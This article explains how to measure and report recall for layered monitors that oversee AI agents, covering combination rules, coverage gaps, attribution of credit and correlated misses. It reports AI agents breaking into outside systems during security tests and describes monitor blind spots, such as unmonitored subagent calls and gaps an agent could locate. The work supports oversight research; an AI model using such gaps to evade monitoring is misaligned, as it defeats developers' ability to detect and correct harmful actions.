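# Reporting the recall of each layer and of the whole system in stacked AI monitors

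## How monitoring layers are combined and scored

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files and sends requests over networks, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. A company that gives an agent this much freedom usually wants a way to notice when it does harm, and one check is seldom enough. A typical monitoring system has three checks, called layers. The first is a filter that takes little compute, such as a set of rules or a small classifier, and looks at nearly everything the agent does. The second is a language-model monitor, another model instructed to read a record of the agent's work and judge it. The third is a human reviewer, who reads the small amount of material that the automated layers pass on. A bad case is anything the system should catch, whether a single action or the transcript of a whole session. AI control, the study of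 overseeing a model that may be misaligned (one that may pursue goals its developers never intended), relies on these stacks of layers.

Developers stack layers mainly because running the most capable monitors on all traffic is expensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers therefore often run cheap monitors widely and keep the strong ones for riskier activity. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes one cheap monitor, which applies fixed rules and makes no model calls. It halts a task at the second tool error, for instance, or when the agent's answer contains a number that appears in none of the agent's observations. The monitor takes a median of seven microseconds per task, while the agent's own model calls take 3.6 seconds, about half a million times as long. However, it is useful for little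 beyond filtering failed tool calls.

After several of its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for other cases. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, under 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others as severe.

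Speed also matters when the check has to come before the action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can stand in for the human who would otherwise approve each command. Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. A fast filter outputs a single yes-or-no token, and if it flags the action, a slower stage reasons about the action in writing. Most actions pass the filter with almost no delay. Other monitoring runs offline, after the agent has acted, so it can be slow, but sometimes the damage is already done by the time it finds a problem.

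Another reason to combine layers is the hope that they will catch different problems. Rules check every action the same way, but they match only the patterns that someone thought to write down. A language-model monitor can follow a long transcript and judge whether an action fits what the user asked for. A human reviewer may know things that aren't in the transcript, such as whether the team had agreed to delete a database, and can decide what to do next.

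### Counting hits and misses

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are bad, and a filter examines them all. These numbers are invented, but every measure that follows is calculated from a table of counts like these.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the layer catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of bad cases it misses, 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the layer flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. Low precision is expected when bad cases are rare, and the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is only 1% here. Medical and veterinary texts call recall "sensitivity", and their "specificity"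 is one minus the false-positive rate.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these. The filter in the table gets 9,782 of 10,000 actions right, or 97.8%, but a filter that never flagged anything would get 99%.

Precision means little without the base rate. In one trial of the rule-based monitor described above, the monitor stopped the agent on 186 tasks. An unmonitored control run had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly, so the monitor's precision was 54%. This was worse than chance, because 70% of the control run's answers were wrong, and stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers.

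Measuring recall requires knowing how many bad cases there were, which nobody knows for live traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore test their offline monitors on synthetic attacks, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI). Synthetic attacks are transcripts that a developer constructs to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Recall on these transcripts carries over to real misbehaviour only to the extent that the transcripts resemble it.

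Recall also depends on what counts as one case. When Anthropic ran part of its offline monitoring over the transcripts of its security incidents, the monitor flagged about half of the actions that the model Claude Opus 4.7 took during its attack. That is a recall of about 50% if each action is a case. If the whole attack is one case, the monitor caught it, because a few flags are enough to bring a transcript to somebody's attention. Both scores are correct, but readers need to know the unit to compare either one with other results.

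### The union rule and the confirmation rule

We now add a language-model monitor to the filter. Run by itself on all 10,000 actions, the monitor catches 85 of the 100 bad ones and flags 99 harmless ones. Its stand-alone recall, meaning its recall when it examines every bad case in the test, is therefore 85%. Both layers flag 72 of the bad actions and 27 of the harmless ones. These overlaps have to be counted, because the two stand-alone recalls do not determine them. The pair's performance depends on what the system does when the layers disagree.

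| | Bad actions caught, of 100 | Harmless actions flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Monitor alone | 85 | 99 | 46% |
| Union rule | 93 | 270 | 26% |
| Confirmation rule | 72 | 27 | 73% |

Under the union rule, the system counts a case as caught if any layer flags it. Adding a layer can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate either rise or stay the same. Under the confirmation rule, the system counts a case as caught only if a later layer confirms the earlier layer's flag. Adding a layer can only remove flags, so both rates either fall or stay the same. A system's combined recall is the recall of the whole system under the rule it actually uses. In the table, the same two layers monitoring the same actions have a combined recall of 93% in one row and 72% in the other.

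Medicine has long used both rules under other names. The union rule is called parallel testing, in which an animal counts as healthy only if every test is negative. Ohio State University's *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel* recommends it for animals when missing a disease would have serious consequences. The confirmation rule is called serial testing. Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series* recommends it when a vet wants to be sure that a positive animal really has the disease and accepts some loss of sensitivity.

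The choice between the two rules also affects cost. As Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* points out, either rule can spare some patients the second test. If one positive is enough, nobody needs to retest the positives; if both tests must be positive, nobody needs to retest the negatives. The two savings may be similar for patients, but they are very different for agent traffic, because almost all actions are harmless and the filter flags very few. In the example, the monitor has to read 278 actions under the confirmation rule and 9,722 under the union rule, 35 times as many. A developer who puts a cheap filter in front of an expensive monitor to save money has therefore, in practice, chosen the confirmation rule. However good the monitor is, the system then cannot catch more than the 80 bad actions that the filter flags. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts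 had the same kind of limit, because Claude could find an incident only in a transcript where the simple scan had already found signs of internet access.

These guarantees hold only if the existing layers stay unchanged. But a developer who adds a confirming layer may loosen the filter in front of it, since the new layer will remove false alarms, and combined recall may then rise. That is a good reason to add the layer, but the gain comes from the looser filter, and measuring it requires testing the new arrangement.

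Many real systems mix the two rules. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the pipeline that monitored the company's internal agents. The pipeline began with two language-model monitors. The first read only what the agent had just produced, and the second also read the preceding transcript. A flag from either could go forward, which is the union rule. Further filters then removed common kinds of false alarm, including 95% of the second monitor's flags. A tool summarised what was left, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. These later stages all follow the confirmation rule. Adding a monitor at the front of such a pipeline can only raise its recall, while adding a later filter can only lower it.

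A recall figure for a system like this is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states the rule for combining the layers and the point at which a case counts as caught. If 95% of flags are dropped before a researcher reads them, counting every flagged case as caught can give a much higher recall than counting only the cases a researcher reads.

### Coverage

Everything so far assumes that each layer receives every bad case. Coverage is the share of bad cases that a layer receives for examination. Multiplying coverage by the share of examined bad cases that the layer catches gives the share it catches overall. For example, a monitor that examines 75% of the bad cases and catches 80% of those catches 60% of all bad cases.

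Charnock and colleagues describe several ways coverage can fail. Some traffic may be exempt from monitoring, the criteria that sort traffic may send risky activity to a weak monitor, or incomplete records may leave gaps in the transcript the monitor reads. They also give real examples. When METR, an independent evaluation group, examined Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it found that the monitors missed every call to a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts to do part of a job. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. A similar gap affected Anthropic's investigation of its security incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set of runs that had also had internet access. The fourth incident was among those runs, so reading the searched transcripts more carefully would not have found it.

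Developers who publish a coverage figure usually give the share of traffic that they monitor. This equals the share of bad cases that they monitor only if bad cases are spread evenly through the traffic. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went without monitoring. Yet its monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the monitoring did not identify the break-in.

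Sampling also complicates the figure, which can come out too low. Anthropic's fuller monitor sampled 25% of tool-using steps from the most common agent set-ups, but it still covered most of that material because most transcripts have many steps and each step includes the earlier ones. If each of ten steps has an independent 25% chance of selection, the sample will include at least one of them 94% of the time.

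Anthropic acknowledged in April that its pipeline left out some agent use, and judged the gap to be "more similar to a fixed reduction in classifier recall" than to an opening that the model would exploit. That is the multiplication above, which is reasonable if bad cases fall into the gap by accident, but not if the agent can work out where the gap lies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* has since announced that offline monitoring now extends to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

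### One figure for a whole stack

Developers seldom publish enough about their stacks for an outsider to do this analysis. GovAI notes that Anthropic gives the rate at which its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not the rate at which those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. The April risk report does include a trial of one later stage, on five transcripts. Under the confirmation rule, the published rate is an upper limit on the share of attacks that reviewers see, and the true share could be anywhere below it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. If employees notice only blatant cases, this shows high recall only on the cases that are easiest to detect. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

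A combined figure would measure how much the system catches, but not which layer catches it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how much information such a figure can leave out. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which the agent asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automatic classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the classifier missed.

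Anthropic presented human review and the classifier as alternatives. But a company could run both, block a command if either flags it, and announce that its two-layer system, human review included, catches 90% of dangerous commands. That would be true, since the system would catch 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. But customers couldn't tell from the announcement that human review adds about half a percentage point, or that human review alone would catch 13.6% if the classifier failed. If the company blocked a command only when both flagged it, the same reviewers and classifier would stop 137 commands, or 13%.

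## What combined recall reveals about each layer

Anthropic's testers and its classifier judged the same 1,053 commands, so the counts show directly what the two would catch together. Developers often know each layer's recall only from a separate test, and have to estimate the combined recall.

### Combined recall under the union rule

Take two layers that catch 60% and 50% of bad cases. Under the union rule, the system misses a case only when both layers miss it, which is a joint miss. The layers' miss rates are 40% and 50%. If their misses are independent, the 50% layer does no worse on the cases that the 60% layer missed than on any others, so it misses half of them. Joint misses then make up half of 40%, or 20%, and the pair catches 80%. Each further independent layer multiplies the joint misses by its own miss rate, so for n layers with recalls r₁ to rₙ:

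combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the same formula for medical tests. The formula requires the layers to be independent among the bad cases. Two useful layers will agree on most traffic because neither flags harmless actions, but that agreement doesn't affect recall. The formula fails when some bad cases are hard for both layers, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely.

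Unless the layers catch cases independently, their separate recalls only narrow combined recall to a range. The union rule keeps every flag, so combined recall is at least that of the better layer, which is 60% here. It is at most the sum of the two recalls, which it reaches when the layers never catch the same case. Here the sum is 110%, so the limit is 100%. The table shows both extremes and the independent case for 100 bad cases.

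| | Both layers catch | Only the 60% layer catches | Only the 50% layer catches | Neither catches | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Independent | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| As little overlap as possible | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

These limits are known as the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, and separate recalls alone cannot give a tighter range. The combined recall of the invented filter and monitor from the earlier tables falls within this range. The filter catches 80% of bad actions, the monitor catches 85%, and together they catch 93%. If the layers were independent, they would together catch 97%, and both would catch the same 68 of every 100 bad actions. Both layers actually catch 72, and these four extra overlaps make the combined recall four points lower.

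For real tests, the range of possible combined recall can be wide. Böttcher and colleagues combine three Covid antigen tests with recalls of 74.8%, 68.1% and 68.7%. Combined recall would be 97.5% if the tests were independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 74.8% to 100%. They warn that such tests may not be independent, and they measured the overlap in a different set of nine antibody tests. On average, two of those tests both came up positive in infected people 1.42 times as often as they would if they were independent. For two tests that each catch 60% of cases, that much overlap would lower combined recall from 84% to about 69%.

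The formula is even less reliable when the same test is run twice. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stool test that caught nine of ten bowel cancers. The formula predicts that two rounds of the test would catch 99%, but the second round also missed the cancer that the first had missed, so the two rounds together still caught 90%. Ten cancers are too few to show how much a repeat usually adds (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%). But a developer who runs one monitor twice over each transcript has the same reason to distrust the formula, since the second run may miss what the first missed.

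### Two systems that both catch 91%

A system's combined recall does not determine the recall of any one layer. Suppose a developer reports that three layers under the union rule catch 91% of bad cases, and gives no other figure. Any one layer could then have a recall anywhere from zero to 91%. The three recalls must add up to at least 91%, so the best layer catches at least 30%. If the reader assumes independence, that minimum rises to 55%, but it is still possible that one layer catches 91% and the other two catch nothing.

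Here are two systems of independent layers that fit the announcement.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone recalls | 90%, 5%, 5% | 60%, 55%, 50% |
| Joint misses | 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 9% | 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.50 = 9% |
| Combined recall | 91% | 91% |
| Recall without the strongest layer | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = about 10% | 1 − 0.45 × 0.50 = 77.5% |

System A depends almost entirely on its 90% layer. If a bug or an adversary disables that layer, the other two let nine out of ten bad cases through. System B would still catch more than three quarters of bad cases without its best layer.

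Publishing the three stand-alone recalls next to the 91% would expose system A. It would not show how well system B performs without its strongest layer, unless the layers are independent. Suppose the 55% layer catches everything that the 50% layer catches. Together they catch only 55%, and the 60% layer must supply the rest of the 91%. Alternatively, the 60% layer may catch nothing that the other two miss, in which case they catch the full 91% without it. Both arrangements match all four published numbers, so finding the recall without the strongest layer requires going back to the individual cases and counting those that at least one of the other two layers caught.

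### Combined recall under the confirmation rule

When a later layer has to confirm an earlier layer's flag, the recalls multiply instead of the miss rates. The multiplier for the later layer is its conditional recall, meaning its recall on a stated subset of bad cases, here the ones the earlier layer flagged:

combined recall = first layer's recall × second layer's conditional recall on what the first layer flagged

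In the invented example, the filter flags 80 of 100 bad actions and the monitor confirms 72 of those 80, or 90%. Combined recall is 80% × 90% = 72%. With a third stage, combined recall would be 72% times that stage's recall on the 72 actions that reach it.

Using the monitor's stand-alone recall of 85% would have given 68%, which is too low. The 85% is an average over the actions the filter flagged, of which the monitor catches 90%, and the ones the filter missed, of which it catches only 65% (13 of 20). According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests tend to agree, the second generally does better than usual on the first test's positives and worse on its negatives. Overlap therefore lowers recall under the union rule and raises it under the confirmation rule.

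Many texts multiply the stand-alone recalls anyway. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, multiplies recalls of 95% and 80% to get 76% for the pair. This is fairly safe when both recalls are high. Here, the true combined recall must lie between 75% (the sum of the recalls minus 100%) and 80% (the weaker test's recall). For layers with recalls of 60% and 50%, the product is 30%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

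Under this rule, a weak stage lowers the whole system's recall. A reviewer who confirms only half of the real attacks that reach them halves the system's recall, however good the earlier layers are. A weak first layer also limits the total, as Fanshawe and colleagues point out for medical tests. If every layer had to agree, system A, with its three independent layers, would catch 0.2% of bad cases, and system B would catch 16.5%.

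Combined recall is an upper limit on each layer's own recall under the union rule and a lower limit under the confirmation rule, where the system catches a case only if every layer flags it. If a filter and a monitor together catch 72% of bad cases under the confirmation rule, each would catch at least 72% if run alone.

That is reassuring, but it does not show which layer misses the bad cases. The 72% combined recall could come from a filter that passes on 72% of bad cases to a monitor that confirms them all, or from a filter that passes on 90% to a monitor that confirms 80% of those. In the first system, a better monitor would not raise recall.

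### Scoring a single layer

The obvious remedy is to publish a score for each layer, but there are several possible scores, and they can differ sharply. The table shows them for the filter and the monitor. A layer's added recall is combined recall with the layer minus combined recall without it.

| | Filter | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone recall | 80% | 85% |
| Conditional recall on the other layer's catches | 85% (72 of 85) | 90% (72 of 80) |
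| Conditional recall on the other layer's misses | 53% (8 of 15) | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Added recall under the union rule | 8 points | 13 points |
| Added recall under the confirmation rule | −13 points | −8 points |

Stand-alone recall is the easiest measure to compare between systems because it does not change when the developer alters another layer. For the same reason, it does not measure overlap between layers. Measuring stand-alone recall also requires a separate experiment in which the evaluator gives a late layer all the bad cases, including those that an earlier filter would have dropped in deployment.

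Conditional recall measures how well the layer performs in its actual position. It can't be interpreted unless the developer names the subset it was measured on. "The monitor catches 90%" and "the monitor catches 65%" are both true here, and a developer selling the system will prefer to report the higher figure. Conditional recall also changes whenever the earlier layer changes, even if the monitor stays the same. The subset may also be tiny. In the bowel cancer example, the second round's conditional recall on the first round's misses is 0%, based on one patient.

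Added recall comes closest to measuring what the system would lose without the layer, which is what a budget holder wants to know. Negative values are normal under the confirmation rule.

Some evaluations instead count the cases that only one layer catches. Under the union rule, this measures the same thing as added recall, because removing a layer loses exactly the cases that no other layer caught. These counts don't add up to combined recall. Of the 93 actions the system catches, 8 are caught only by the filter and 13 only by the monitor, so the other 72 count toward neither layer.

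### Why good layers can seem to add nothing

Suppose two layers each catch 90 of 100 bad cases, and 89 of those are the same cases. Together they catch 91. If either layer fails, the other still catches 90, so each has an added recall of one percentage point. A manager trying to save money could take that as a reason to drop both layers, but then all 91 cases would be missed.

If the first layer has 90% recall, an independent second layer with only 10% recall catches a tenth of what the first misses, which adds one percentage point to combined recall. A nearly complete backup can also add just one point, so stand-alone recall, 10% for the weak layer and 90% for the backup, is needed to distinguish them.

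*TRIS* (2026) tests three filters against attackers who plant false documents in the sources that a question-answering system searches. With no defence, 67% of the attacks succeeded. The first filter alone cut this to 33%, the second alone cut it to 4%, and the two together cut it to 3%. The first filter therefore lowered the success rate by 34 percentage points on its own, but by only one point when added to the second. When attackers tailored their text to the system, the second filter alone cut their success rate only from about 74% to 71%, while the first alone cut it to 57%. Removing the first filter because it added only one point in the earlier test would have removed the more effective of the two against tailored attacks.

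Attack success is only a rough stand-in for recall. Against the tailored attacks, the first and third filters cut success by about 17 and 3 points when used separately, but by 46 points together. Catches with no overlap would add up to only 20 points, so the explanation in *TRIS*, that the filters' catches barely overlap, can't account for the full drop. A likelier explanation is that each filter removes some of the planted documents, and an attack fails once too few are left.

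### Added recall depends on the order

Developers often report how much recall each layer adds to the layers counted before it. These figures depend on the order in which the developer counts the layers, even when the system and the arrangement of its layers stay the same. Under the union rule, the filter and the monitor have a combined recall of 93%. Counting the filter first credits it with 80 percentage points and the monitor with 13. Counting the monitor first credits it with 85 points and the filter with 8.

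Three layers can be given credit in six different orders. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Saleem, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three layers, so each layer's credit can be calculated for all six orders. The attacks were prompt injections, instructions that an attacker slips into text the model will read. One layer screens the user's message, another labels and scans the documents that the chatbot retrieves, and the last audits the chatbot's reply. Averaged over three models, 71.4% of attacks succeeded with no layers and 11.3% with all three, a drop of 60.1 percentage points. The table divides that drop among the layers according to the order in which they get credit.

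| Order of crediting | Message screening | Document labelling | Reply auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, documents, reply | 27.2 | 12.7 | 20.2 |
| Message, reply, documents | 27.2 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| Documents, message, reply | 20.3 | 19.6 | 20.2 |
| Documents, reply, message | 11.1 | 19.6 | 29.4 |
| Reply, message, documents | 11.9 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| Reply, documents, message | 11.1 | 16.2 | 32.8 |
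| **Average** | **18.1** | **16.5** | **25.5** |

Message screening lowers the attack success rate by 27.2 points when it is the first layer added, but by only 11.1 when it is the last. Document labelling lowers it by 19.6 points when added first and 15.4 when added last, so which of the two layers ranks higher depends on the order. Message screening probably contributes less when added last because it stops many of the same attacks as reply auditing. With those two layers running, 26.7% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 24% if the layers were independent.

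In Saleem and colleagues' table, the three layers used alone lower the attack success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points, or 79.6 in total, but together they lower it by only 60.1. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the layers' combined effect exceeds the sum of their individual contributions. The combination did do better than independent layers would have, since 11.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with the roughly 17% that independence predicts. The false-positive rates are also odd. Message screening alone stopped 5.1% of harmless queries, but the full system stopped only 4.8%, even though the two later layers cannot undo a block made by message screening. I would therefore treat the table as a worked example and not as good evidence about these particular layers.

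A strict layer can also make the others look less useful. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested all eight on-off combinations of three layers in a system that answers questions about building rules. For questions that an attacker had targeted with false documents, a filter on retrieved text raised the share of correct answers by 43.5 percentage points alone, but by only 9.7 with both other layers on. The filter worked the same way in both settings, but one of the other layers refused to answer whenever it could not confirm a statement from the cited evidence, and it refused so often that most of the answers the filter had protected never reached the user.

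### Averaging over every order

The last row of the table of orders is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. It is each layer's added recall, averaged over all possible orders. As *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains in a different setting, the shares always sum to the total, and a part that never adds anything gets zero. Two layers that add the same amount in every combination get equal shares. The Shapley value is the only division that has all these properties and allows shares from separate tests to be summed, a result that *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) also cites.

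This calculation clearly distinguishes the two systems with 91% combined recall. In system A, the 90% layer gets 85.6 points and the others get 2.7 each. In system B, the shares are about 34, 30 and 27. The calculation needs the combined recall of every subset of layers. Under the union rule, one test provides all of these if every layer examines every bad case and the evaluator records which layers flagged each one. The recall of any subset is then the share of bad cases that at least one of its layers flagged.

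But the Shapley value is an average, so it doesn't show how much recall remains when a layer fails. The two redundant layers, with 90% recall each and 91% together, get 45.5 points each. Two layers that catch 45.5% each and never catch the same case also get 45.5 points each. Losing one layer leaves the redundant pair with 90% recall and the other pair with 45.5%.

The shares also depend on what the developer counts as a layer. In the filter-and-monitor system, the filter's share is 44 points and the monitor's is 49. If the developer adds an exact copy of the monitor, which catches nothing new, the filter's share drops to 32 and the two monitors get 30.5 each. A developer could make language-model monitoring look more important by listing it twice.

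### What "without the layer" means

Calculating a layer's added recall, averaged or not, requires the system's recall without that layer, so evaluators have to decide what happens to the cases the layer would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, show how much this choice can matter. They studied BARBICAN, a gateway built in their own research group that checks an AI model's tool calls for attacks. Its earlier stages send borderline inputs to a classifier called the arbitrator, which received 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts in the test.

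With the arbitrator running, the gateway's recall was 80.7%. When the researchers switched it off and allowed the borderline inputs through, recall fell to 75.3%, a difference of 5.4 points. But the gateway is designed to treat those inputs as malicious when the arbitrator is missing. Measured that way, recall without the arbitrator is 80.8%, so the arbitrator slightly lowers recall. The number of decisions that changed ranged from 12 to 674, depending only on how borderline inputs were handled with the arbitrator off.

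Besides removing a layer, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend leaving it in place and running the system twice, with all the layer's verdicts overwritten as "malicious" in the first run and "benign" in the second. In BARBICAN, the two runs differed on 152 inputs, because later rules blocked every other borderline input regardless of the arbitrator's verdict. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect arbitrator could do no better than one that always answered "malicious". Consistent with this, replacing the arbitrator with a much stronger classifier changed almost nothing. Of 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed, 16 had their layers measured by removing or isolating parts, and only one came with a full account of what happened to the inputs of a layer that had been switched off.

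## Why layers miss the same cases

In the invented example, seven in 100 bad actions get past both the filter and the monitor, but only three would if the layers' misses were independent. Misses can overlap like this even when the layers share no code or data, as long as some bad cases are harder to catch than others.

### When some cases are harder

Suppose half of the bad cases are familiar, meaning they resemble attacks the developer has seen before, and half are novel. One layer misses 10% of the familiar cases and 70% of the novel ones, so its overall miss rate is 40%. A second layer has the same two miss rates, and on any single case its verdict is independent of the first layer's. Together, the layers miss 1% of the familiar cases (10% × 10%) and 49% of the novel ones (70% × 70%), or 25% of all bad cases. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 16% (40% × 40%).

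Multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates how often both layers miss, because a miss by one layer is evidence that the case is novel. Of every 40 cases that one layer misses, 35 are novel, so the other layer misses 62.5% of them instead of its usual 40%.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for N-version programming. In that method, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee gave each input x a number θ(x), the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on x. For monitoring, θ(x) is the chance that a layer drawn at random from a population of similar layers misses bad case x. The chance that two separately drawn layers both miss it is θ(x)², and averaging over all bad cases gives:

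joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, the average of θ is 0.4. Its two values, 0.1 and 0.7, are each 0.3 away from the average, so the variance is 0.09 and the joint miss rate is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. A variance can't be negative, so the joint miss rate is never lower than the product of the two layers' miss rates. The two are equal only if every case is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They also warned against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence, since the extra joint failures come from the spread of θ, not its average.

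Assuming independence understates joint misses by a larger factor as layers are added. For three layers like these, assuming independence gives 6.4% joint misses and the model gives 17.2%. For five, the figures are 1% and 8.4%. Most cases that get past the early layers are novel, and each further layer catches only 30% of those. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar effect under majority voting. In one of their examples, programs failed on an average of two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it took seventeen.

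These results are averages over many random draws. As Eckhardt and Lee point out, two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. The model gives a developer good reason to expect overlap between layers, but the developer can only measure that overlap by testing their own layers.

### Layers that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew all their programs from one population, so the same inputs were hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs that teams develop by different methods. What is hard for one method may then be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of a case for layers A and B, the formula becomes:

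joint miss rate = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. The table pairs the layer from the example with three possible partners, each with a stand-alone recall of 60%.

| Partner | Familiar cases it misses | Novel cases it misses | Joint misses | Combined recall, union rule |
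|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 10% | 70% | 25% | 75% |
| No particular strengths | 40% | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| Opposite strengths | 70% | 10% | 7% | 93% |

A second layer with opposite strengths might be a detector of unusual behaviour, which flags novel attacks but has come to classify familiar ones as normal. Together, the two layers have higher recall than they would if their misses were independent.

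Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied both models to the search for faults in a single program, which is closer to monitoring. They used data from 27 students who read code and 36 who ran tests on two railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. In one program, readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%. If their misses were independent, one reader and one tester would both miss 21.7% of the faults, but the model gave 17.9% because readers and testers tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of readers missed one fault, while 81% of readers but only 28% of testers missed another. Two readers would both miss 25.3% of the faults, and two testers 32.9%.

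In the other program, the same two methods both missed a fault 19.9% of the time, slightly more than the 19.4% expected if their misses were independent. Each program had only eight faults. No student used both methods, so the joint figures are calculated by assuming that a reader and a tester are independent on any one fault. They still show how the same two methods can complement each other on one set of faults and not on another.

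The choice of test cases can therefore hide an overlap. If a developer tested the two layers that share the same strengths only on novel attacks, each would miss 70% and together they would miss 49%, the rate expected if their misses were independent. The overlap would appear only if the test also included familiar attacks. A test made up of synthetic attacks from a single recipe risks hiding an overlap in the same way.

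### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on the same million random inputs and compared its output with a reference program's.

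Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, so if the two programs failed independently, they would be expected to share less than one failure.

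About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. If that applies to monitors, debugging each layer separately may leave misses that overlap more than the original ones did.

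Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment, calling its programming process casual and its testing inadequate. They also cited their own experiment, in which teams removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests. They also objected that their critics had counted identical faults rather than coincident failures. Many of the 27 programs had failed on the same inputs because of mistakes that looked unrelated, so counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. A NASA group led by Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 programs written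 by a method close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in arguing that failures are not independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, treats the assumption of independence as untenable. But Knight and Leveson tested only one small application, and they never claimed that redundancy was useless. In their data, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004%.

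In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different languages often did not prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from two of the specification's fifteen conditions, where many programs used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

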